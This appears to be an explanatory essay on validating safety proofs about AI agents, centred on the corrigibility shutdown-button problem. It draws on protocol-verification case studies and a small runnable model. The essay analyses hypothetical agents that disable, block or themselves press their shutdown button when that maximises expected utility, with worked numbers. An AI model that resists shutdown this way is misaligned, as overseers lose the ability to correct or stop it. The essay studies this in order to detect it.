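# Checking safety proofs about agents with executable models

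## How a safety proof can be correct and still say nothing

A safety proof for an artificial agent is a mathematical argument that an agent of a given design has some property its operators want, such as not resisting when they switch it off. Such a proof can be free of mistakes and still give no assurance, because the mathematical model may describe something other than what its author had in mind. Perhaps nobody in the model can press the off switch, or the agent can reach its goal in a way that nobody thought of. One remedy is to write the model in a form that a computer can run, and then look at what the agent does.

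### Agents, utility and the shutdown button

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, whether a robot, a program or an abstraction on paper. Its policy is the rule that gives its action in every situation. A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. An optimal policy gives the agent the highest possible expected utility. Theorists like agents with optimal policies because they can work out what such an agent does without knowing how it works inside.

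Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its authorised overseers without resisting or manipulating them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies it in a very small setting. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which before acting again.

Suppose an agent earns 10 units of utility by working undisturbed and 0 if someone presses its shutdown button, and the chance of a press is one half. Working then has an expected utility of 5. If the agent can give up 1 unit to disable the button first, it is certain of 9, so the optimal policy disables the button, even though nothing in the utility function tells the agent to resist its operators. If the designer gives the agent c units for shutting down, working is worth 5 + c/2, and disabling the button stops being worthwhile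 once c passes 8. Once c passes 10, however, the agent does best to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues proved the general result that an agent will give up utility to prevent a press if the reward for shutdown is too low, and to cause one if the reward is too high.

They asked that the utility function of a corrigible agent meet at least five conditions, which they called desiderata:

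1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents, or successors to itself, only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all five, and they were not sure the list covered everything corrigible behaviour should involve. Later writers have still used it as a definition of corrigibility. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, proved that a certain design satisfies all five. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no single reward signal can satisfy all five across a certain class of environments, and instead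 proposed five separate utilities in strict order of priority. A workshop version by Nayebi (2026) keeps the same definition.

Holtman's result and Nayebi's impossibility result can both be correct, although their headline claims seem hard to reconcile, because each applies to its own model. Nayebi's class of environments includes an action that replaces all later rewards with a large constant. Holtman limits the guarantee to universes that are not "hostile", meaning that they contain no force strong enough to break the safety features. Readers need to examine these details to judge the value of either theorem.

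### What a proof checks

A theorem about shutdown states that, in a model of the agent and its world, a property holds whenever a set of assumptions holds. The model, the assumptions and the property together make up the specification, the formal statement of what the author claims.

The result about setting the reward too low uses the small model with two actions and a button. Its main assumption is that the agent has a "manipulative" action available, which lowers the agent's utility somewhat and makes a button press less likely. The result is that the agent prefers this action when the reward is below some threshold. The proof is half a page of easily checked algebra. But Soares and colleagues remark that the formula for a manipulative action is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent that takes extra trouble to make its subagents corrigible, and so reassures the programmers,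 fits the formula just as well, and the algebra is the same in both cases.

Software engineers describe this gap as the difference between verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification describes the product people wanted. In 1984 Barry Boehm phrased these as "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction for proofs, in which verification establishes that the property follows from the declared assumptions and validation assesses whether the definitions capture the intended behaviour.

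*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives a simple example. A programmer wants a program that factors numbers, and specifies that, given C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but the programmer had forgotten to exclude 1 in the specification. Even with 1 excluded, the program could return −1 and −14. Smith thought computer scientists should call such results proofs of "relative consistency" rather than proofs of correctness, because they show only that two formal descriptions agree.

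Security software can also pass its proofs and still be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security programs that AI coding agents wrote and a proof tool then checked. One of them implemented FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. Its encoding routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The tool verified every proof obligation, and the routine passed the published test cases for the smallest size. Only the test cases for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

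### Model checkers, proof assistants and executable models

A model checker is a program that explores the reachable states of a model and looks for one where a property fails. Suppose a model has an agent that is on or off, a button that is up or down, and a wire between them that is intact or cut. That gives eight combinations, and the checker can visit every one that the rules allow. If the property is "after a press, the agent is off", the checker may return a counterexample as a trace, the sequence of states and actions in one run: the agent cuts the wire, the operator presses the button, and the agent keeps running. This trace explains why the property failed. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* observes that when a property holds, most model checkers answer "yes" without explaining why, and that the reason may be an error in the property or in the model.

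A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Because it checks an argument instead of going through states as a model checker does, it can handle statements about infinitely many agents or environments at once. A person, or increasingly an AI system, supplies the argument. The program cannot check whether the statement being proved means what it was intended to mean. According to Lean's manual, a successful check is valuable only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something, begins with questions that a command can answer, such as whether the files compile and which axioms the proof uses. No command can answer its last question, which is whether the work proves what its author claims.

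*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with a specification that a person had written in Lean. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications and a faulty helper definition in one further task, and the benchmark's makers accepted every finding. An AI agent had proved programs correct on 34 of these 81 flawed tasks. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 where the error made the specification too weak, but on only 21 of the other 64. The paper calls this comparison exploratory, and textbook exercises are very different from theorems about agents, so I would not assume the same rates for those theorems. The direction of the difference still makes sense because weaker claims are easier to prove, so an easy proof is a reason to reread the statement.

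An executable model is a specification that a computer can run. Someone chooses a starting state, lets the agent act, and reads the trace. If the model is small and finite, a model checker can go through all of its runs. Otherwise, one tests a sample of them, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) warns that passing tests on some inputs does not guarantee correct behavior on the others. Running and proving can be done together. Zhai and colleagues use a framework called K, in which one definition of a programming language can be used both to run programs and to prove things about them, and Holtman developed a simulator of a shutdown problem alongside the proofs.

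### Six kinds of specification error

A specification error is a mismatch between the specification and what its author meant. Such errors in theorems about agents fall into roughly six kinds.

A theorem's assumptions may contradict each other. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so such a theorem is true whatever its conclusion. Lean's manual gives an example in which adding one false axiom makes Lean accept a proof that 2 equals 5. Lean cannot check whether the axioms a user adds are consistent. A shutdown theorem might assume that the agent halts at once whenever the button is pressed, that it always finishes a task it has begun, and that operators sometimes press the button in the middle of a task. No agent can satisfy all three assumptions, so the theorem doesn't apply to any agent.

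A safety proof can be correct but uninformative if the condition it covers never arises in the model. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the classic example of a system that must acknowledge every request. If a modelling mistake prevents any requests, the system passes. Similarly, one could prove that an agent always obeys its shutdown button in a model where no operator ever presses it. Logicians call a statement vacuous if it is true only because its condition never arises or its assumptions contradict each other, and model-checker developers have developed ways to detect this. A vacuous proof can still have a true conclusion. *SpecGuard* (2026), which uses Lean to show that some programming tasks conflict with their own tests, reports a case where the verdict was right but the proof had no bearing on the test.

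Sometimes a term in the specification has no defined value. Utility indifference, a proposal for the shutdown problem, compensates the agent for a button press so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing one. The compensation depends on what the agent expects given a press, and if the agent has an action that makes a press impossible, that expectation is zero divided by zero. A careful reader can spot this gap on paper, but a proof assistant may fill it unnoticed. Sosso and colleagues found specifications that went wrong because Lean returns a default value when a program reads past the end of a list, and because subtraction on its natural numbers stops at zero. Ties cause a related problem: Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that if a designer keeps an agent exactly indifferent to shutdown, the action it selects will often be undefined.

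A proof can also establish a property weaker than its name suggests. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound if everything it admits is intended (⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧) and complete if it admits everything intended (⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧), where ⟦ψ⟧ is the set of behaviours the formula admits and ⟦η⟧ is the set the user intends. The sorting specification is complete but unsound. A theorem called "shutdown safety" that establishes only that the agent halts after a press is also complete but unsound, because an agent that prevents the press by gluing the button in place satisfies it too.

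Papers sometimes acknowledge such a gap. Nayebi's theorem on "exact single-step corrigibility" covers four of the five desiderata and leaves the fifth, about subagents, to a later theorem. The desiderata may also be too weak. Holtman mentions a follow-up paper with an agent that provably satisfies all of them but is still less corrigible than one would like.

The model may also leave out something that happens in the world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a large force of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not predicted. Smith argues that a formal proof would not have helped, because it would have relied on a model that left out the moon. Carey gives a shutdown example in which an agent is hard-coded to obey the button wherever the button works, but the world contains a path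 around those places. A theorem about the same agent in a world without that path would be correct but would not cover the danger.

Last, an agent that correctly maximises its utility may do something nobody intended, even if the model is adequate and every term is well defined. Soares and colleagues found such a case in their own version of utility indifference. An agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its utility function assigns 5 to watching the toss and 10 to first building a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The agent builds the arm because it evaluates its options as if the button will not be pressed, and with the arm in place, no press implies heads.

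An error can fit more than one of the six kinds. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) sorts errors more coarsely, into invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions. It discusses an old bug in binary search, where the informal proofs treated integers as unbounded but integers on real machines overflow. That bug can be classed as a wrong property or a wrong assumption. The six kinds don't include invalid proofs, which a proof assistant makes rare. A finer sorting is useful only if different checks find different errors, and there is some reason to expect that they do.

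Running the model reveals only some of these errors. Smith's programmer saw 1 and 14 in a single run, but no run at the smallest size revealed the fault in FrodoKEM. Smith also doubted that simulation could have revealed that the moon was missing, because a simulation rests on the same kind of model as the proof and would have left the moon out too.

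## What industry found when it ran its specifications

Much of the record of running formal specifications comes from protocols, the rules by which computers on a network exchange messages. Some of these protocols had published proofs, and others had passed long reviews and tests, before anyone ran a model of them. They give some idea of the errors that running a model can reveal after a proof or review has missed them.

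### A protocol with a proof and an attack

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder proposed a way for two parties on a network, usually named Alice and Bob, to make sure they are talking to each other. Each has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a secret key, which is needed to decrypt it. Each also makes up a nonce, a random number for use in a single run. Apart from the steps that fetch the public keys, the protocol has three messages:

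1. Alice sends Bob her nonce and her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends back Alice's nonce together with his own, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice returns Bob's nonce, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so whoever returns Alice's nonce should be Bob. Only Alice can decrypt the second, so whoever returns Bob's nonce should be Alice.

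Needham later helped to make this argument formal. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990), in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out rules for what each party is entitled to believe. For example, if Alice believes that she shares a key with Bob and receives a message encrypted with it, she may conclude that Bob once sent it. From these rules they derived that Alice and Bob end up knowing each other's public keys and sharing a secret. The derivation exposed one weakness in the protocol, since each party has to assume that the message containing the other's public key is recent. It did not expose the flaw that Lowe (1995) published in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, 17 years after the protocol appeared.

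*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) showed how the model checker FDR finds the attack. FDR takes a description of a system and a description of the traces its designer allows, and looks for a trace of the system that isn't allowed. Lowe's model had one Alice who could start a run, one Bob who could answer, and an intruder. The intruder could intercept messages, decrypt anything encrypted with his own key, replay what he had seen, and build new messages from nonces he knew. He was also an ordinary user of the network, so Alice might start a run with him. The model allowed him any of these actions at any time, and FDR searched the combinations.

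The property Lowe checked was that Bob accepts a session with Alice only if Alice has started a run with Bob. FDR returned a trace of eight events after which Bob wrongly accepts. If we call the intruder Charlie, it goes as follows:

1. Alice starts an ordinary run with Charlie, sending him her nonce and her name encrypted with his key.
2. Charlie decrypts this, encrypts the contents again with Bob's key, and sends the result to Bob as if it came from Alice.
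3. Bob replies with both nonces, encrypted with Alice's key. Charlie cannot read the reply, so he passes it on to Alice unchanged.
4. Alice finds her own nonce in it, takes it for Charlie's answer, and sends back the other nonce encrypted with Charlie's key.
5. Charlie can now read Bob's nonce. He returns it to Bob, who concludes that he has been talking to Alice.

Alice and Bob follow the protocol exactly, so a reader who checks the messages one at a time sees nothing wrong. The attack needs two overlapping runs, but the proof considers only the run between Alice and Bob. The proof also assumes that Bob believes his nonce is a secret between himself and Alice, but in the attack Alice gives that nonce to Charlie. Lowe called the earlier proof incorrect, but the fault is in its assumptions, not its steps. Burrows and colleagues had written in their introduction that they did not attempt to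 deal with an untrustworthy party. Meadows (1996) likewise explains in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that the logic assumes the parties keep their secrets, and Charlie does not keep Alice's nonce secret.

Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice expects Charlie's name there, so she rejects the message that Charlie forwards. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a system with one Alice and one Bob. To cover larger systems, Lowe proved by hand that any attack on one would imply an attack on the small system. The proof assumes that an intruder cannot cut an encrypted message into usable pieces, and Lowe warns that some common ways of encrypting long messages let an intruder do this.

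Needham disagreed that the protocol had failed. In *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, Paulson (2022) recalls that Needham was "jolly annoyed". The 1978 paper assumed an intruder who controls the network but is not one of its users. Such an intruder cannot carry out Lowe's attack, so Paulson considers the protocol correct by its own criteria. On this view, later readers were wrong to take the result to cover dishonest users as well.

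FDR found the attack only because Lowe had put a dishonest user into the model. This supports Smith's doubt that a simulation can reveal what its model leaves out. But to write the model, Lowe had to decide whether the intruder was a user, and the trace showed that the attack depended on that decision.

Meadows analysed the full protocol with a different tool, the NRL Protocol Analyzer, which starts from an insecure state and searches backwards. It reproduced Lowe's attack and found new ones, including one in which Alice mistakes a nonce for a name. Meadows attributes the new attacks to different assumptions, not to any weakness in FDR. Such attacks also need to be checked against reality. Paulson complains that researchers have reported "attacks" that could never happen, such as one that puts two nonces into a field wide enough for one.

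### Chord and its seven invariants

Chord is a method for letting many computers share storage without a central server. Its members form a ring in order of their numerical identifiers. Each member keeps a pointer to the next one, called its successor, and a list of further successors in case the first fails. Members can join, leave or crash at any time, and each regularly runs routines that repair the ring. The designers presented Chord in 2001 and listed "provable correctness" among its main features, meaning that once members stop joining and failing, the repairs eventually restore a single, properly ordered ring.

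*Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy* (Zave, 2010) reports that the only proof of Chord's correctness covered the case where no member fails, and that it relied on ill-defined terms and unstated assumptions. A companion paper by Chord's designers also listed invariants, properties that are supposed to hold in every state the network can reach. Zave modelled the whole protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy, a language well suited to describing graphs, and kept the designers' assumptions about failures. *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (Zave, 2012) reports that none of the seven claimed invariants held for the version in the original paper. Four of the seven are essential, because the repair routines cannot restore the ring if any of those four fails.

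One of the counterexamples starts with two members, 25 and 60, each with a list of two successors. The first successor of 25 is 60, and its second, once around the ring, is 25 itself. Now 31 joins between 25 and 60, and 19 joins between 60 and 25. The repair routines change the first successors, so 25 points to 31 and 60 points to 19. Then 31 and 19 crash before a separate routine has updated the second successors. Member 25 falls back on its second successor, which is still 25, and member 60 likewise falls back on itself. The network has split into two rings of one member each, and neither can find the other.

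The designers had assumed that a failure never leaves a member without a live successor in its list. This assumption does not rule out this kind of split. It holds throughout the example because 25 is alive and is on its own list, which is easy to miss if one thinks of the list as spare connections to other members.

Zave found these counterexamples by hand, working backwards from a broken state, and then used the Alloy Analyzer, the program that checks Alloy models, to confirm that each was a possible run. The Analyzer could search only traces of fewer than five events, and a typical counterexample had about 20.

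It is also unclear how much the flaws mattered in practice. David Wetherall, who wrote the public review printed with the 2012 paper, noted that operators may have their own ways of dealing with broken rings, such as restarting isolated machines. Other critics said that every implementer had already fixed the flaws, or that they were too unlikely to cause trouble. Zave answered in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (2016) that some implementations still had the flaws and that users had reported that Chord systems were unreliable. Nobody seems to know how much of that unreliability came from the protocol.

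The 2016 paper also gives a corrected protocol, whose proof rests on a two-part invariant. If each list has r successors, every list must contain at least one live member, and there must be at least r + 1 members that no list skips over. The original Chord violates the second part because it starts with a single member, an error Zave had not reported in 2012.

Zave supported the corrected version with a hand proof for networks of any size and an automatic check in Alloy for networks of up to nine nodes. The check did not explain why the protocol works, but experiments with the model showed which statements were likely to be true and so worth trying to prove. With lists of two successors, checking draft versions on six nodes instead of five exposed many new counterexamples, but larger networks exposed no more. The hand proof had a fault, and Zave later replaced part of the argument for one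 theorem on the web page *How to Make Chord Correct*. The Alloy model had already been used to check that theorem on small networks.

### Amazon's experience with TLA+

Zave's results helped persuade Chris Newcombe, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, that formal methods could work on real systems. Newcombe tried Alloy but found no practical way to express some of the data structures Amazon uses, so he settled on TLA+, a specification language based on set theory and logic, with a model checker called TLC. Amazon's engineers began using formal specification in 2011. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes the results.

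Their best-known case is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath designed the mechanism that keeps the copies consistent, tested it under simulated network failures, ran it for long periods under heavy load, and wrote detailed informal proofs. The proofs exposed several bugs in early versions. Rath then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines. TLC found a bug that could lose data if certain failures and recoveries happened in the middle of other work. The shortest trace to the bug had 35 steps. Someone writing a proof by cases has to think of each case, and few people would think of that sequence of steps.

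By 2014 Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Newcombe and colleagues give details for six components:

| System | Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs, some with traces of 35 steps |
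| EBS (disk storage) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 | No bugs found, one missed |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and an optimisation verified |

The bug that the engineers missed violated a liveness property. A safety property rules something out, such as losing data, while a liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as a reply to every request. The engineers had not checked any liveness property of the lock-free data structure, so TLC could not detect the bug.

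*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), the published version of this account, describes a test of TLA+ on a known bug. Several design and code reviews had missed the bug, and Amazon had found it only after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ spent two weeks learning the language and writing a specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but TLC found a different trace in which the problem still occurred. A second, stronger fix passed. In another case, two engineers separately wrote quite different specifications of one algorithm, and both found the same bug.

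### What Amazon uses now

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes a much wider set of methods. Amazon still uses TLA+, and *Fifteen Years of TLA+* (Brooker, 2024) lists databases, computing services and storage among the current uses. But TLA+ left several problems unsolved.

Brooker and Desai write that many Amazon engineers struggled to learn TLA+ once its use spread beyond the first teams, apparently because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Amazon's 2014 account had reported that engineers at every level could get useful results in two to three weeks. Because of this difficulty, Amazon turned to P, an existing language that it has been developing since 2019. In P, a designer describes a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages, which is how most of Amazon's engineers already think about their systems. The S3 team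 used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write, and removed several design errors early on.

Another problem was the gap between a design and the code that implements it. Engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how they could know that the code matched the verified design, and the 2015 article said that they could not. Since 2023 Amazon has had a tool called PObserve, which checks whether the P specification allows the behaviour recorded in a running system's logs. Engineers also use deterministic simulation, in which they run a distributed system in a single-threaded simulator that controls timing, message order and every other source of randomness. They can then test a particular sequence of events, such as one that has caused a bug before, without waiting for it to occur.

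Amazon's engineers could not use TLA+ to check for a third problem. A brief overload can make clients time out and retry, and the retries can keep the system overloaded after the original cause has gone. Such a system may satisfy its safety and liveness properties and still be useless to customers. In 2014 Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict this from a model. Amazon now simulates such behaviour, sometimes from existing TLA+ and P models, although Brooker and Desai say the tools are still at an early stage.

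Amazon also tests its systems with random inputs and injected faults, and its engineers write proofs where a mistake would be especially serious, as in Cedar, its language for access permissions. The models are also commercially useful. Engineers modelled a commit protocol for the Aurora database in P and TLA+ and saw how to reduce it from two network round trips to one and a half without losing any safety property.

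### How far to trust these reports

The accounts of Amazon come from its own engineers, some of whom had spent years promoting these methods inside the company. Newcombe and colleagues report that TLA+ added significant value in all ten systems, and they describe no abandoned projects. Only the later article emphasizes the difficulty of learning TLA+, which must have discouraged some teams. The academic cases have a similar bias, because a flaw in a famous protocol usually makes a better paper than a model that finds nothing. We therefore cannot tell from these reports how often running a model finds an error.

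These cases also give little evidence on whether the same effort would have worked as well elsewhere. Rath was convinced that more reviews and testing would not have found the DynamoDB bug, and may be right, but nobody tried. Rath used the model checker last, so it could find only bugs that the proofs and tests had missed. If Rath had used it first, it might have found the bugs that the informal proofs exposed, or it might have missed some of them. The bug that Amazon already knew about gives a better comparison, because the reviewers and TLC both checked the same design and the same failed fix. But that is only one algorithm, and it was already known to have a bug when an engineer modelled it.

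Anyone can check a counterexample without relying on the honesty or enthusiasm of whoever reported it. They can follow Charlie's messages or the two crashes in Chord and see that the protocol allows them. These cases show that experts can publish, review and test a design for years and still miss an error that a very small model can expose. One Alice and one Bob were enough for Lowe, and six nodes for Zave's draft models.

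Proofs also contributed a lot in these cases. Lowe and Zave both needed one to go beyond small systems, and Rath found real bugs through informal proofs. Failed proofs can be useful too. Burrows and colleagues had suggested a variant of another protocol, and Paulson found an attack on it because he could not prove a guarantee he wanted. He describes this in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*, which he put online in 2021.

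One of Paulson's proofs also turned out to be misleading. The protocol scrambled its keys with a simple operation called exclusive-or. Paulson had no means of reasoning about exclusive-or, so he verified a version that used ordinary encryption instead. The actual protocol was badly broken, since any dishonest participant could obtain all the keys issued in a run. Running Paulson's version would not have revealed the flaw, because that version left out exclusive-or.

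### Protocols and maximising agents

A shutdown problem resembles a protocol in some ways. Both have a few participants, each with a few possible actions. The order of events matters, and the designer wants to know whether any sequence ends badly. Lowe's intruder is also a little like a dangerous agent, since he may do anything within his powers.

But the intruder has no goal, whereas the shutdown theorems concern an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. A property that holds whatever the agent does also holds for an agent that maximises utility, but few shutdown properties are that strong. If an agent can disable its button, a model checker that explores every possible action will return a trace in which the agent does so. The designer already knows the agent can disable the button and wants to know whether it would choose to.

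The answer can depend on a single number. The agent in the earlier example disables its button if the reward for shutting down is 7 units, leaves it alone at 9 and presses it at 11. The same actions are available in all three cases, so a list of possible traces does not distinguish them. A program has to calculate the expected utility of each action before it can produce the trace of what the agent does. Protocol engineers have less experience with this kind of question. In 2024, Brooker listed failure probabilities and other quantities among the things Amazon still wanted its models to cover.

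Small models are also harder to justify for agents. Lowe proved that a small system was enough, and Zave could point to the symmetry of a ring. A theorem about agents may cover every utility function and environment in some class. Checking a model with three actions gives little evidence about the rest of that class unless someone gives a similar argument that a small model is enough.

The error with the 35-step trace is probably the least relevant to shutdown, because the best-known models of the shutdown problem last only two or three steps. The other errors could occur in a model of any length. A theorem about an agent may leave out a participant, as the proof about Alice and Bob did, or rest on an assumption that permits more than it seems to, as in Chord. Its author may also forget to state a property that matters, as Amazon's engineers did with the lock manager.

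## Writing a shutdown problem as a model that runs

Writing a shutdown problem as a program requires settling questions that a paper can leave vague, such as whether a human can press a button that the agent has blocked. The three-action button model is about as small as such a program can be, with one agent, one human and two periods, so a reader can check every number in it by hand.

### The choices an author has to make

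A model's state is whatever can differ from one moment to the next. In the button model, it consists of the period and whether the agent is running or stopped. Anything outside the state stays fixed, which can affect the results. As in many models of agents, the reward function is outside the state here, so nothing can alter it. Soares and colleagues used such a model and found that their design gave the agent no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes this finding partly to the model, and puts the reward function inside the state, where the agent or anything else can overwrite it.

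In period 1 the agent can work for a reward of 2, block its shutdown button for a reward of 1, or press the button itself, also for a reward of 1. If the author left out blocking, the agent would never block, and a theorem to that effect would be worthless. Holtman instead allows every sequence of commands that the agent could send to any device that might ever exist. The proofs can then cover agents that build new equipment, although the simulator only handles worlds that are finite in size and time.

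After the agent works, the human presses the button with probability q. This human has no goals and ignores what the agent does. An author could instead leave open whether the human presses, as Lowe did with the intruder's actions, but then the agent would have no expected utility to maximise and would need another rule, such as choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. The human could also be a second player with preferences, which turns the model into a game. Holtman treats people as part of the world's physics, like the weather, to avoid assuming that the agent will distinguish a person it can send messages to from a machine it can control.

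It is easy to define a button press wrongly. In this model, the agent stops if it presses the button itself, or if it works and the human then presses the button. If it blocks the button, it keeps running and the human does nothing. An agent that blocks therefore passes the check "whenever the human presses the button, the agent stops", because the human never presses a blocked button. If the model instead lets the human push a blocked button, and records the push separately from its effect, the same agent fails the check, although its rewards and choice are unchanged.

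Shutdown also needs a definition. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), shutdown is a state that the agent moves to. The paper acknowledges that an agent can meet this definition even if it resists for a while or improperly influences the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. A stricter condition called shutdown instructability excludes such agents. An agent that presses its own button would also meet the looser definition, although under the third of the five desiderata it should have no incentive to do so.

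The decision rule in the button model is to maximise expected total reward, and the agent knows q and all the rewards. With more periods, the usual method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. If V(s) is the most that the agent can expect to earn from state s onwards, then

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ p(s, a, s′) × (R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, p(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. V is zero once the model has ended, so a program can calculate the last period first, then the one before it, and so on. Holtman's simulator works in a similar way but discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. Its agent predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of the simulator, which Holtman says makes superintelligence "not that difficult" to implement in a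 toy world.

The last choice is the horizon. In period 2 a running agent earns 10 and a stopped one earns 0, and then the model ends. Without period 2 the agent would work whatever the value of q, because it would have no later earnings to protect. If a running agent earned 10 in each of n later periods, and the human still had only one chance to press, blocking would be better than working whenever q exceeded 1/(10n). With a hundred later periods, that threshold would be one in a thousand. A short horizon also makes it impossible to tell an agent that delays its shutdown from one that prevents it.

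### What the agent does

The whole model fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
reward = {work: 2, block: 1, press: 1}
later  = {running: 10, stopped: 0}

next(work)  = {stopped: q, running: 1 - q}
next(block) = {running: 1}
next(press) = {stopped: 1}

value(a) = reward[a] + sum over s in next(a) of next(a)[s] * later[s]
best     = largest value(a)
optimal  = every a with value(a) = best
```

Working is worth 2 + 10(1 − q), or 12 − 10q. Blocking is worth 1 + 10 = 11, and pressing is worth 1. At q = 0.5 the values are therefore 7, 11 and 1, and the agent blocks the button. Other values of q give a fuller picture:

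| q | Work | Block | Press | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11 | 1 | Work |
| 0.05 | 11.5 | 11 | 1 | Work |
| 0.1 | 11 | 11 | 1 | Work or block |
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 1 | Block |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 1 | Block |

Below q = 0.1 the agent leaves the button alone even without a safety mechanism, but only because a press is too unlikely to justify giving up a unit of reward to prevent it. An author who tested a new design only at q = 0.05 could easily credit the design for this behavior. Pressing the button is never optimal for the agent here, but the model includes that action because a designer can make it optimal by rewarding the agent for shutting down.

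### All behaviours and optimal behaviours

*Model Checkers*, part of the documentation for the Quint specification language, explains that an "OK" from a model checker guarantees that no sequence of steps in the model violates the property. This is the right test for a protocol because its designer does not know what an intruder will want to do.

An ordinary checker is usually too strict for the button model. For every value of q, it finds a trace in which the agent blocks the button, even at q = 0.05, where no optimal agent would block.

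The theorems concern optimal behaviour. One part of Nayebi's impossibility result, for example, compares the best return the agent can expect if it shuts down now with the best it can expect if it doesn't. If the second is strictly higher, the optimal policy does not shut down. The result does not cover agents that choose badly, which might shut down anyway.

An ordinary model checker has trouble with optimality because it checks one trace at a time. *Breaking the limits of TLA+ model checking* gives the example of four threads that each add one to a shared counter. A single trace can show that the final value is not always 4, but it takes two traces to show that the final value varies. Optimality is even harder to check, because a trace in which the agent blocks and earns 11 doesn't show what it would have earned by working, and the value of working is itself an average over two traces,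 one with a press and one without.

One solution is to calculate the optimal actions, remove all others from the model, and check every behaviour that remains. At q = 0.5 only one trace remains, in which the agent blocks. At q = 0.05 two remain, because the agent works and the human may or may not press. The checker can then treat the model like any protocol, but it will check the wrong agent if the initial calculation is wrong.

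The other solution is to use a tool that does the calculation itself. PRISM is a model checker for systems that involve chance, including Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which an agent chooses actions and chance determines what happens next. The button model is an MDP. According to the *Strategies* page of PRISM's manual, a property of an MDP usually covers all possible strategies, PRISM's word for policies. A user can ask for the highest reward any strategy achieves and for a strategy that achieves it. PRISM can also export the model with only that strategy's choices, for further checks.

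The PRISM manual warns that when a user estimates a property of an MDP by sampling runs, the simulator picks the agent's choices at random, with equal probabilities. These estimates are easy to confuse with results for an optimal agent. At q = 0.5, the sampled agent would block the button only a third of the time and earn about 6.3 on average, whereas the optimal agent always blocks and earns 11.

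### Ties between optimal actions

At q = 0.1, working and blocking are both worth 11. Most programs that search for a maximum return only one answer, often the first they find, so the order in which the actions are listed can determine whether the output shows an agent that leaves its button alone or one that blocks. The pseudocode above avoids this by returning every optimal action.

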